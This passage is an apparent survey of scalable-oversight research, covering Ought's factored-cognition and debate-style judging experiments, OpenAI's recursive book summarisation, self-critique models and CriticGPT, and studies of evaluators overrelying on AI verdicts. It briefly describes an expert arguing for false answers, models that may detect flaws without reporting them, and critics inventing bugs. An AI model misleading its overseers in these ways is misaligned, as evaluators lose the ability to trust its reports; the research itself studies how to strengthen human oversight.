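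The result is weaker evidence against relays than it seems. The players spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, while one of them working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes. Many relays ended early. The researchers declined to conclude that relays are much less efficient, since practised players might do better. On one problem, the same faulty line of code passed through 41 players because nobody had time to understand the program well enough to find it. One participant recalled opening ten-page documents and needing the full ten minutes to read them. He made the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which he could do without understanding the rest.

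Ought then moved to tasks arranged as a tree, and in March 2019 it also switched from having people divide the work to having them divide the checking. It reasoned that if an expert or a model can already produce an answer, people don't need to produce it again in small steps, and that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review. One was honest and the other tried to convince the judge of a wrong answer, but neither could invent quotations. The judge could ask them up to six questions, and each question started a new round in which a new judge decided which expert's reply to trust.

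By October 2019, Ought had not shown that this worked reliably. The trees also grew too large to manage. One ran for more than two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments among 22 people, without reaching an answer to the original question. Ought responded by having the experts agree on a single branch to explore, which let rounds finish but left the rest of the tree unexamined.

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) reports a later, simpler experiment that used reviews by the film critic Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then built an argument for the claim out of subclaims, each backed by short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Judges saw one step at a time. Some decided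 whether the quotations supported a subclaim, and others decided whether the subclaims, if true, would support the main claim. The claim passed only if judges accepted every step.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations, one step each | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

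People who had read almost nothing could therefore catch some bad arguments. But the researchers chose the cut-off for accepting a step after seeing the data, and separately for each row. With another plausible cut-off, accuracy in the last row fell to 55%, hardly better than rejecting every claim. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step. The small gap between the last two rows matters most here, because the extra layer of subclaims is the part that resembles amplification. Ought says its results don't show whether that layer helped, even though some judges in the last row had more text to read.

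### Dividing the work of a language model

By 2023, language models could do the leaf tasks, and Ought was building Elicit, an assistant that answers questions about research papers. Reppert and colleagues used it to test dividing questions by trial and error. A developer starts with a rough division and runs it on papers for which the right answers are known. The developer then traces each mistake to the step that caused it, divides or rewrites that step, and runs the full process again.

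One task was to read the report of a medical trial, say whether the trial used a placebo and, if so, describe it. The starting version picked the most relevant paragraph and asked a model to answer from it. It correctly said whether there was a placebo in 71% of 48 trials, and the final version did so in 98%. On 20 trials, the share of placebo descriptions that were correct rose from 25% to 65%. On another task, reporting how many participants had stuck to their treatment, accuracy rose from 53% to 70%.

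The details support factored cognition less than these gains suggest. For the placebo question, the team wrote one division that copied their own reasoning, first listing the groups in the trial and then asking whether any looked like a placebo group. A simpler one asked the same question of every paragraph and pooled the answers. Nearly all the improvement came from the simpler one. A keyword search got 94%, although it could describe the placebo correctly in only 10% of cases. More steps did not always help. When the team added a step to discard redundant paragraphs, accuracy on the treatment question fell from 61% to 54%.

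Reppert and colleagues explain that dividing the question mostly helped their model make better use of a long document. A model that handles long documents well would benefit less. The developer also had the correct answers throughout, which a person would not have on the tasks amplification is meant for.

### The case against

Critics of factored cognition usually argue from how large organisations work. They say that companies have a strong financial incentive to divide mental work well, and most employees honestly try to help, yet large organisations are notoriously bad at it. These critics see HCH, an endless tree of people consulting people, as an infinite bureaucracy, and they argue that real bureaucracies get worse as they grow.

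An evaluator with an AI assistant faces much the same difficulty as a business owner drawing up a contract with a lawyer. The owner knows what the business needs, the lawyer knows the law, and neither wants to mislead the other. Still, an owner who was also an expert in contracts would usually end up with a better one, because part of the owner's knowledge is tacit, meaning that they could not write it down if asked. For example, the owner may not realise that a clause would ruin their relationship with a supplier until they see it, and the lawyer doesn't know to ask.

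Other problems require one person to understand all the parts. An engineer who had worked on hardware projects described laser problems that were best solved by changing the software, and chip problems that went away once somebody realised the team had slightly misunderstood the customer's requirement. A person given only the question about the laser would never think of changing the software. Ten engineers can manage by explaining things to one another until they understand most of the same things, but a hundred engineers with a tenth of the time each could not. The transit designs could fail in the same way at many points. If a tunnel is expensive, the best solution may be to move a station, but the copy of X estimating tunnel costs has no reason to suggest that.

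Critics accept that factories and competitive markets divide some problems very well. But amplification requires that people be able to divide the great majority of hard questions, and their subquestions too. A single part that people cannot divide may spoil the whole answer.

### Replies

Defenders argue that identical models share a goal, so they would have no reason to hoard credit or protect a department, as employees of a company might. Critics answer that even friendly start-ups of twenty people have coordination problems. A stronger reply is that a company has to teach its procedures to each new employee, whereas the copies of X are all the same model, which has to learn a procedure only once. Designers could therefore use much more elaborate procedures than any company does. At least one prominent critic found this persuasive, but wanted someone to try such procedures on people first.

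Another reply is that individual thinkers also divide problems. A physicist who spends a year on one problem works on one piece at a time. But the physicist has a memory of all the other pieces, which the tree lacks. The disagreement is about how much of that memory written subanswers can preserve. They preserved little in the relay experiment, though ten-minute turns are very short. One defender who had predicted the poor results said he would have been much more hopeful about 30-minute turns.

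X doesn't have to work in pieces itself, and Christiano and colleagues thought that it might learn rules of thumb that treat a problem as a whole. This answers the complaint that working in pieces is slow and clumsy, but it helps less with insights that the pieces miss. If none of the pieces covers moving the station, the combined answers won't mention it, and a model trained to copy those answers is not rewarded for suggesting it. The reward version of amplification is more likely to produce such an insight, because X can propose the move itself, provided that the criteria H and the assistants use allow for it.

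The two sides also hold the method to different standards. The owner with a lawyer does worse than the expert owner but surely better than the owner alone, which is enough to satisfy the 2018 assumption. The higher standard matters for Christiano's larger aim of matching systems built without such care. If important questions are hard to divide, amplification could improve the training signal on many tasks and still not achieve that aim.

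### Which tasks models solve better in parts

Recent studies of language models give some idea of which tasks divide well. They compare one model instance working through a task in sequence with several instances that share the work. They don't test whether dividing a task helps a person judge better, and *MAS-Orchestra* (2026) warns that several instances may perform better simply because they use more computation.

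With that advantage reduced, dividing the work usually does worse than using a single model. *PACE* (2026) collected 360 comparisons between systems of several agents and a single model that could sample several answers. The systems of several agents did better in 24% of them. The gains clustered in a few situations, including work that splits into parallel parts. *PACE* cites Kim and colleagues, who found gains on looking up financial information but losses on software and planning tasks, where each step depends on the one before.

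*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) offers a formula for those losses. If a task has k steps and passes between agents h times, its total cost is

C = k · c_step + Σⱼ (c_comm + c_recon,ⱼ), with j running from 1 to h

Here c_step is the effort needed to do a step, c_comm the effort needed to pass on a message, and c_recon the effort needed to work out what the previous agent knew. The programmers who spent their ten minutes reading were doing this last kind of work. With a single agent, only c_step applies, so handing over a strictly sequential task is worthwhile only if the next agent brings new information or a new ability. On PlanCraft, a benchmark of strictly sequential planning tasks, the same paper cites drops in performance of between 39% and 70% when several agents shared the work.

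Dividing easy tasks helps little because models already solve most of them whole. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025) reports 93.2% accuracy for a model that reasoned step by step in one answer, and 92.3% for one that first made a plan and then carried out each part separately. The second method used six times as many tokens. Dividing a task can also introduce new errors. In *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents* (2026), small models did worse when one stage planned and another acted, partly because the planner left out fields that the second stage needed.

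The effect also depends on the model. *WybeCoder* (2026) had models write programs and prove them correct. Dividing the proof into subgoals helped Gemini 3 considerably, while two Claude 4.5 models and GPT-5 did better working in sequence. But the subgoals also made the system's work easier for people to follow, which may matter more for amplification than a small loss of accuracy. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) made a similar tradeoff by dividing a task into single steps, which created more places for errors but let the system correct them as they arose.

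One finding in *PACE* is more encouraging for amplification. In work by Tran and Kiela, several agents did better than one when each could think for only 100 tokens, but the advantage disappeared at 500. Dividing the problem helped when no single agent could think it through within its limit. A person who has to judge a hundred-page design in an afternoon faces a similarly tight limit, though current models seldom do.

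### Signs that a division is failing

The clearest sign that a question has been divided badly is that the subanswers are all correct but don't settle it. In one of Ought's film arguments, the main claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer stressed the film's politics and was excited that it was spreading. The reviewer was in fact pleased about the film's artistic treatment of history. The subclaims seemed to support the main claim, but there was no subclaim that the politics were the reason for the excitement, and judges missed this gap. They missed a similar lack of evidence in eight of the nine false claims they accepted under one of the cut-offs.

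Developers can check for this fault by giving trusted subanswers to the person or model that combines them. If the final answer is still wrong, the problem is in the subquestions or in how the subanswers were combined, and better assistants won't fix it. Reppert and colleagues ran a check of this kind on the treatment question. When they supplied the right paragraphs by hand, accuracy rose from 53% to 77%, so about half of the errors had come from failing to find those paragraphs. The rest remained even with the right text. It also helps to let evaluators report that the subanswers conflict or don't settle the question. In the 2018 puzzles, H returned a question mark in those cases. A person who must choose between two answers has to guess instead, and the guess doesn't show that anything was wrong with the subanswers.

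The other sign is that evaluators keep asking to see the whole text. Another of Ought's claims was that a film was about a group of high-school activists, and the quotations referred to them as "rich kids" and "slumming brats". A reader of the whole review would know that the characters were adults who behaved childishly, since one of them had finished college. The relevant hints were spread across perhaps 5,000 characters, so no 200-character quotation could replace them. Longer excerpts may be enough if evaluators ask for more context only occasionally, but if they ask on most items, the answer probably depends on the whole document, and the developer needs to divide the question differently or find someone with time to read it all.

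## A full-scale trial: feedback on summaries of whole books

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained models to summarise whole books using feedback from people who had not read them. OpenAI's labellers needed more than 12 hours on average to read a book, and over an hour more to summarise it. The project was an early large test of amplification with real people in the role of H. Christiano and Leike, who were the lead authors on the two 2018 proposals, managed the team.

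The models came from the GPT-3 family and could read only 2,048 tokens at once, while the training books, mostly fiction, averaged over 100,000 words. Neither the model nor the labeller could take in a whole book, so the researchers divided the text for both.

### From passages to a book

A program cuts the book into passages, preferably at paragraph breaks. The model summarises each passage, the program joins neighbouring summaries into a new text, and the model summarises that. This repeats until one summary is left.

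| Level | What the model summarises | Longest summary allowed | Number in a typical book |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (leaf tasks) | About 600 tokens of the book | 128 tokens | About 200 |
| 1 | 10 to 13 summaries from level 0 | 192 tokens | About 20 |
| 2 | Up to 8 summaries from level 1 | 384 tokens | A few |
| 3 (usually the top) | The summaries from level 2 | 384 tokens | 1 |

Only the leaf tasks contain the book's original text. The program also supplies as many earlier summaries from the same layer of the tree as will fit, to give the model some idea of what has happened so far.

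### One node, from input to reward

The first task at level 1, for example, covers roughly the opening 7,000 tokens of a novel. The best model available summarises the twelve or so passages, and the program joins the results. The model in training then writes candidate summaries of the joined text, typically three. A labeller reads the joined text and picks the better summary in each pair.

Under the instructions, labellers compare summaries on coverage, accuracy and coherence. At higher levels, they also consider whether a summary describes larger developments or just lists events. Longer summaries have an unfair advantage because they can include more, so labellers judge which summary uses its length better. A set of three comparisons generally took 10 to 15 minutes, about as long as writing one summary.

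The reward model trained on these choices gives each summary a score r, which serves as its reward. The difference between two scores is the model's estimate of the log odds that a labeller would prefer summary A to summary B:

log [P(A preferred) / P(B preferred)] = r(A) − r(B)

If summaries A and B have equal scores, each is equally likely to be preferred. If A's score is 1 higher, A would be preferred about 73% of the time. During reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the summarising model from drifting too far from its starting point, which is usually a version trained to imitate summaries written by labellers.

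Each reward applies only to the node where the labeller gave the verdict. A labeller who prefers one level-1 summary to another hasn't indicated which of the twelve summaries below it helped or hurt, so Wu and colleagues treated every node as a separate task. This keeps training simple, but a leaf summary can receive full reward even if it omits a clue on which the ending depends.

Labellers also judged each summary only against its immediate input. If a leaf summary named the wrong murderer, a level-1 summary that repeated the mistake counted as accurate. The researchers would have preferred labellers to judge each summary against the part of the book it covered, with the lower summaries as help and the original text available for checking. They started with the simpler version because their models could not read enough text at once, and because checking would have complicated the software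 and the labellers' work.

### What the labels cost

Reading and summarising a whole book took over 50 times as long as one task in the tree. Wu and colleagues estimated that in the time spent on 100,000 of their labels, people could have summarised at most 2,000 books. The tree therefore produced more labels in the same time, but a label on a whole-book summary may well teach the model more than a label on one passage. Labellers could also have spread the reading time over several summaries of each book, although in practice they found it difficult to make the summaries distinct.

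On leaf tasks, a labeller took about 1.8 minutes to make a comparison and about 6.5 minutes to write a summary. In a test with a model of six billion parameters, training on 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 comparisons worked about as well as training on 10,000 written summaries. With twice as much data of each kind, the mixture was clearly better. Comparisons therefore became the better use of labellers' time once the model could write a passable summary.

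### Training on inputs that keep changing

Training started with the opening passages of each book, then added the first level-1 task, then moved to the full tree. The researchers moved to the next stage when the summaries looked good enough, since asking people to judge summaries of nonsense would have wasted time.

This order also reduced a problem that arises when a model trains on its own earlier outputs. Suppose version 1 of the model summarises the passages, and labellers compare level-1 summaries based on those passage summaries. Training on their choices produces version 2, which writes different passage summaries, so its level-1 inputs differ from the ones it trained on. Training version 3 on new labels based on version 2's output would recreate the mismatch.

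This is called auto-induced distributional shift. It is worse higher in the tree, where the model wrote all the input, and later in the book, where the model relies on more of its own earlier summaries. Wu and colleagues did not measure how much harm it did. They generally found that more training on passages improved the ratings at level 1, so the benefit of better inputs seems to have outweighed the harm from unfamiliar ones.

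The 2018 loop dealt with a similar difficulty by collecting new data throughout training. In the book trial, the researchers built the trees before each run of reinforcement learning, sometimes with older models, so the inputs could lag well behind the model in training. They left open whether building the trees during the run would work better.

### The verdict of people who had read the book

For the final test, Wu and colleagues chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, a website for readers. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. They agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of two model-written summaries was better.

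The best model, which had 175 billion parameters, scored 6 on over 5% of its summaries and 5 on over 15%. Human summaries sometimes got the same scores, but were far better on average. At this size, models trained on comparisons also did significantly better than those trained only to imitate labellers.

The researchers had to use recent books because GPT-3's training data already covered many older ones. When they changed the names in a Harry Potter book, the model still replaced "you-know-who" with "Voldemort". On a standard set of questions about books and films, the largest GPT-3 model matched or beat the best published results on most measures without being given any text or summary.

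### What the tree lost

In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character is asked for her hand. The model was given only that passage, and its summary described a marriage proposal, but the rest of the chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance. Anyone given the passage alone might have made the same mistake.

Other information was lost because it was spread too thinly through the book. A growing love or resentment may appear in dozens of small details, none important enough for a passage summary, so a major theme never reaches the final summary. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* left out his presidency. The most common complaint was that the model confused characters. In a summary of *In an Instant* that scored 2, Mo dies in a crash and later appears at a wedding. According to the human summary, Finn dies in the crash and watches over the survivors as a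 ghost.

Whole-book summaries scored significantly lower than the summaries at any single level of the tree. Mistakes from every level end up in the final summary, and a person who has read the book can see them all, whereas a labeller who compares the final summary with its input sees only the mistakes made in the last step. Good ratings within the tree therefore did not reliably show that the final summary was good.

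The researchers also got no benefit from feedback on the higher levels. A model trained only on the first level-1 task and the passages below it did about as well as one trained on the full tree, and the last full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before. One possible reason is that labellers agreed less when the input summaries were less coherent, which made the training signal noisier towards the top. Another is that leaf tasks made up only about a third of full-tree training, although they are roughly nine in ten of the tasks in a real tree. Neither fully explains the decline, and Wu and colleagues could not rule out a bug. The result is awkward for amplification because people need the most help with judgements near the top.

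A small experiment suggests that some of the loss was avoidable. The researchers took 100 questions about books and films and included the question in every step of the tree, so that the model could select relevant details from each passage. By their own count, the final text correctly answered 29 of them, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries. But the whole tree has to run again for each question.

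### How it differed from the 2018 loop

Wu and colleagues describe their method as a form of iterated amplification, and also of recursive reward modelling if the lower-level summaries count as help for the labeller. The method omits several parts of the loop that Christiano and colleagues proposed.

| | 2018 loop | Book summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | A hand-written program stood in for H | Paid labellers |
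| Choice of parts | H picks each subquestion after seeing the last answer | A fixed program cuts the text |
| Order of training | Small and large questions together | Passages first, then higher levels |
| What the model learns from | The combined system's answers | Labellers' summaries and comparisons |
| Result | One model that answers directly | A model that has to work through the tree for every book |

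Because the cuts were fixed, the trial did not test whether people can divide a task themselves. It also left out the last distillation step, because a single model that turned a whole book into a summary would have needed a far larger context window (the amount of text a model can read at once). That step would not have saved much computation either, since most of the computation is in the leaf tasks. But without it, the model could not learn a better way of summarising than working piece by piece.

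The trial showed that people can give useful feedback on parts of a task too large for them to judge as a whole, and that training a model on this feedback improves it. Training on feedback from people who had read the whole book was too expensive to try, so nobody knows how much accuracy was lost by using the cheaper labels.

### Does dividing the text still help the model?

Models no longer need the tree just to fit a book into their context window. The longest novel tested in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) was *The Count of Monte Cristo*. It is close to 600,000 tokens long, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash could each take it in one prompt.

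A model may not use a text well even when all of it fits in the context window. Fu and colleagues compared summaries of 25 famous books written from the full text with summaries written from memory. The summaries from the full text were usually more complete, but for *Ulysses* and *The Count of Monte Cristo*, those from memory often did better. The same two models judged the summaries, and only on completeness, though a manual check of samples from four unusual books generally supported their judgments.

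An older open model did benefit from dividing the book. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, gave Llama 3.1 70B recent novels averaging 133,000 tokens and measured how well the facts in its summaries matched those in expert ones. The model scored 35.2 when it read each book in one go, and 42.2 when it summarized parts of the book and merged the summaries in a tree. The comparison somewhat favours the tree, because the model's window held only 128,000 tokens and longer books lost some of their text when read in one go. Also giving the model key sentences from the book while it merged summaries raised the score to 45.6.

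They checked one novel by hand and found that 60.0% of the claims were correct after a single reading, 59.1% with the tree and 72.7% with the added sentences. One book is little evidence, but the gain in accuracy came from returning to the source text, which Wu and colleagues had wanted to let their labellers do.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, separate the losses from dividing a text into three parts:

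L(system) = L(task) + L(combining) + L(model)

L(task) is what is lost in the division even if the model handles every piece perfectly, as with the request for a dance. L(combining) comes from merging good partial answers badly, and L(model) comes from mistakes on the pieces. Division helps when a single reading gets worse faster than the text gets longer, and when the pieces don't depend much on one another. In the paper's experiments with 2024 models, weaker models working on pieces often beat a stronger model that read everything at once.

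The instructions for each piece may also have to change. To find the second-smallest number in a long list, Xu and colleagues' system asks for the two smallest numbers in each piece, because a piece's second-smallest number alone could be useless. Adding the question to every step of the book-summary tree helped in a similar way.

Newer models can choose how to divide a text. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let a model write code to search a long prompt and call itself on parts of it, and reported large gains with GPT-5 on four kinds of long-text task. But *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) found that, compared with searching the text with code alone, adding these calls helped Qwen3-Coder-480B and hurt GPT-5 in most cases.

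Models show a similar split when checking summaries. *LongNovel* (2026) asked models to detect false statements in summaries of texts between 16,000 and 100,000 tokens long. Each score below is the average of the share of faulty summaries the model caught and the share of sound ones it passed, so guessing gets 50%.

| Model | Whole text, 16,000 tokens | Whole text, 100,000 tokens | In pieces, 100,000 tokens |
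|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | 75.5% | 67.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.2-chat | 78.5% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 78.5% | 83.0% | Not reported |

In the version with pieces, a summary passed only if every part of it passed, so a model that often raised false alarms would reject almost every summary. GPT-5.2-chat's one-point gain could easily be chance, since there were only 100 summaries at that length. DeepSeek-v4-flash did not get worse on longer texts. Companies have since released stronger models than those in any of these studies, so dividing a novel that fits in the context window may now help very little.

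### Does it still help the evaluator?

Reading time still limits human feedback on book summaries, as it did in 2021. *FABLES* (2024) calls it infeasible to pay people to read long books only to check summaries, and instead recruited people who had already read the novels to judge each summary one claim at a time. Ou and Lapata estimate that this work costs $200 to $250 and takes ten hours per book, excluding the reading. Annotators who wrote reference summaries for the Chinese novels in *LongNovel* worked on sections of 2,000 to 6,000 tokens.

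People can struggle to judge summaries even when the source is much shorter than a book. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% of crowd workers passed the attention checks, and many marked errors too often. The researchers suspected that workers marked facts as wrong when they could not quickly find them in the source. Such feedback would teach a model to leave out true details that are hard to find.

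Evaluators therefore still need a way to avoid reading everything, but it no longer has to be a tree of summaries. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) highlighted the quarter of the source sentences most similar to each claim, so annotators could check the claim against the original text. The annotators agreed substantially with each other, but this doesn't show that the highlighting made them more accurate, since they could all have missed the same unhighlighted sentence.

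In the same study, human-written summaries scored well below those of the best models, and even below those of the weakest small model. The texts being summarized were conversations, so the result may not carry over to novels. Where the result does hold, there is less reason to pay people to write summaries for a model to imitate, and more reason to help them judge the summaries the model writes.

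Wu and colleagues thought that giving labellers access to the book would be especially useful if the model could also answer questions about it. Models can now answer questions about a whole novel. A labeller who doubted the marriage proposal could ask for the surrounding scene and find the dance. For a theme spread over dozens of chapters, the labeller would still depend on the model to choose which passages to show.

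## Choosing what help the evaluator sees

When a labeller doubts one line of a book summary, a model that has read the whole book can quote a passage, point out a mistake, explain its reasoning or give a verdict. Each kind of help leaves a different part of the work to the labeller, and the same model can make labellers more or less accurate depending on which kind they see.

The examples in this table come from two experiments described below. The criticism is about a summary of a story set in the video game Minecraft, about a king. The other rows are about the claim that strawberries are a good source of vitamin C.

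| Form of help | Example | What the evaluator still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism | The summary should mention that the setting is a video game | Whether the flaw is real, and how much it matters |
| Search results and quoted evidence | A food database lists 58.8 mg of vitamin C per 100 g of strawberries | What the evidence implies, and whether it is enough |
| Reasoning | Adults need 40 mg a day, so 100 g of strawberries covers it | Whether each step follows |
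| Proposed verdict | Accurate | Whether to accept it |
| Confidence figure | 95% | How far to trust the verdict |

In the 2018 proposal by Christiano and colleagues, H asks the subquestions, so H has to know what to ask. In the experiments below, the researchers decided beforehand what the model would provide. This is less flexible, but it can help a person who would never have thought of the right question.

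### Why criticism can help

Checking a flaw that someone has pointed out can be easier than finding one, because the evaluator only has to look at one part of the answer instead of searching all of it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that sorts words alphabetically. A person has to compare nineteen neighbouring pairs to be sure that a list of twenty words is in order. If a model reports that "evolve" wrongly comes before "estimate", the person only has to compare those two words to confirm the mistake.

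The advantage is smaller when the criticism is hard to check. A reviewer who doesn't know a Python library may be unable to tell whether a criticism involving it is right. An answer that receives no criticism may still be flawed, since the model may have missed the flaw too.

Saunders and colleagues, at OpenAI, tested the idea on summaries of one aspect of a passage. Labellers looked for flaws in summaries by a model, summaries by a person, and summaries in which a person had deliberately hidden a flaw. Some labellers worked alone, while others also saw up to eight criticisms from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. Those with help found about 50% more flaws. They found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those without help. They also rated the model's summaries lower, at 4.9 out of 7 on average instead of 5.6.

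Labellers with help might have reported more flaws only because they accepted bad criticisms. To check, the researchers asked the people who had written the misleading summaries to judge every criticism of them. These writers considered 71% of the criticisms valid when the labeller had help and 73% when the labeller did not, so help barely lowered the share of valid criticisms. The number of valid criticisms per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96. But those percentages imply that the number of invalid ones also rose, from roughly 0.2 to 0.4, and a developer who trains on the criticisms would be training on the invalid ones too.

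The model was useful even though labellers found its criticisms helpful less often than human ones, because it pointed out some things that an individual labeller missed. It may also have detected flaws that it didn't report. Saunders and colleagues compared how well models could identify flawed answers with how well they could point out the flaws, and found no clear sign that the gap was smaller for larger models.

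Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that criticises code written by ChatGPT (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe each one, so they knew which flaws the critic should find. They also used code in which a contractor had already caught a genuine error.

People preferred CriticGPT's criticism to a human reviewer's in 63% of cases on the genuine errors and in more than 80% on the inserted bugs. The first figure may be lower partly because the researchers chose genuine errors that a person had already found. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around 50 minutes on each program.

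The more problems CriticGPT reported, the more likely it was to catch a real bug, but also to invent one. The researchers could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate criticisms for each program and keeping the one with the highest score:

score = r + λn

Here r is a reward model's rating of the criticism, n is the number of passages it criticises, and λ sets the weight given to length. A higher λ favours longer criticisms, which miss fewer problems but raise more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues did not know which value of λ would produce the best training data.

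Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote criticisms about as thorough as CriticGPT's own, with fewer invented bugs. They often deleted comments and seldom added any, so they helped mainly by filtering. Contractors working alone invented the fewest bugs but missed more.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer alongside its criticism. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without criticism, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison is imperfect because CriticGPT had selected the answers in the first group, and its criticism could have persuaded some contractors as well as informed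 them.

Neither study trained a model on the improved judgements to see if it became better. McAleese and colleagues considered this too expensive and assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model. They warned that a critic could introduce new biases, which would be especially harmful if they were consistent.

Many people have since received criticism written by models. The AI conference AAAI-26 piloted AI-written reviews of papers, and *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reported that these scored better than human reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy, in a survey with 5,834 responses. But the survey measured opinions of the reviews, and the RLHF experiments described earlier showed how much approval can differ from correctness. As for the training of leading models, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) states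 that there is still no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight methods in production.

### Relying on help too much or too little

Help can also make an evaluator worse. Researchers usually define overreliance as accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, as Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) explain in *Show me the evidence*. But the evaluator would have made some of those mistakes anyway. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, therefore compare evaluators with and without help on the same items. People overrely if they do worse with help than without it on items the assistant gets wrong, and underrely if they still give the wrong answer on items it gets right.

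Suppose an assistant is wrong about 100 sentences. People judge 61 of them correctly without help and 45 with help. They make 55 mistakes with help, but they would have made 39 on their own, so only 16 are due to overreliance.

It is hard to get people to reject fewer of the assistant's correct answers without also getting them to accept more of its wrong ones, because a persuasive explanation makes them more likely to accept both. Ideally, help would improve people's judgement when the assistant is right and not worsen it when the assistant is wrong.

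### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for this kind of help in fact-checking. They collected 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained raters checked each sentence, and their majority verdict was used as the ground truth.

The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to check a sentence by splitting it into claims, searching the web, selecting word-for-word quotations, explaining what they imply about each claim and giving a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted outputs, which left about 33. The assistant's answer was the majority verdict, and its confidence was the share of outputs that agreed with that verdict. For example, if 20 of 33 verdicts were "accurate", the assistant's answer was "accurate" with 61% confidence.

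Because every output had the same structure, the researchers could show some parts and hide others. They compared ten conditions, each with a separate group of about 72 online workers. One group had no help. Eight saw different combinations of search results, evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence, and the last saw two outputs arguing for opposite verdicts, a simple form of debate. Everyone could search the web. In the instructions, the researchers warned the groups with help that it might be misleading.

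The results below are for the 280 sentences on which the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower. The assistant was right on 60.5% of them, so the workers were on average better than their assistant.

| What people saw | Accuracy where the assistant was right | Accuracy where it was wrong | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change | 68.7% |
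| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |
| Two opposing outputs | No clear change | No clear change | 64.9% |

The 45% is an estimate calculated from the other figures in its row. People shown the evidence, reasoning and verdict gained about 15 points where the assistant was right and lost about 16 where it was wrong. Evidence without a verdict was the only kind of help that benefited people where the assistant was right and did no harm where it was wrong. The small gain where the assistant was wrong could be chance, or its quotations may have been useful even when it drew the wrong conclusion from them.

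People shown the assistant's verdicts did significantly worse than unaided people on the sentences the assistant had got wrong, even though they saw a confidence figure of 62% or lower beside each wrong verdict. Offering a bonus equal to the hourly rate for scoring at least 80% did not remove this overreliance. The bonus raised unaided people's accuracy on those sentences from 61.4% to 67.1%, but people who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict still scored much lower than that.

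The overall gain from evidence was statistically significant (p = 0.023), but nine kinds of help were tested, so one result at this level is only suggestive. Every kind of help made people slower, and those who saw only search results took longest, perhaps because they had to read them all.

### Whether the pattern holds elsewhere

Later studies support showing people the evidence. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to check details that a model had extracted from articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place. On average, 30% of the details were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the extracted answer, and a third had a model's explanation. People with the paragraphs were about as accurate as people with the full article and took less time. People with the explanations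 were also quick, but they accepted more answers and missed more errors.

The explanations in this study were especially risky because the prompt told the model to justify the answer even when it was false. Sometimes the model instead explained that the answer was wrong, and the researchers kept those explanations. The paragraphs saved people time, whereas evidence slowed people down in the fact-checking experiment. This is probably because the alternative here was reading a whole article. For more complex answers, such as a study's recommendations, Irons and colleagues suggest that going to the full article may still be more accurate.

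Giving evaluators an explanation can make them use the evidence less. Warren and colleagues gave 208 crowdworkers claims to check, along with a model's verdict, its certainty and two source documents they could open. Participants named the documents as their most useful source of information, whether the model was right or wrong, but used them less when they also had a written explanation. Those who trusted the system more relied more on its explanations.

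In early trials of that study, participants had unlimited time and were asked whether each claim was true. They often read the documents and ignored the model's verdict. The researchers wanted to study how people use a verdict, so they set a five-minute limit and instead asked participants whether to use the model's prediction. A developer collecting training labels has no such reason to push people towards the verdict, so it may be better to give them enough time to read and ask whether the claim is true, rather than whether the model is right.

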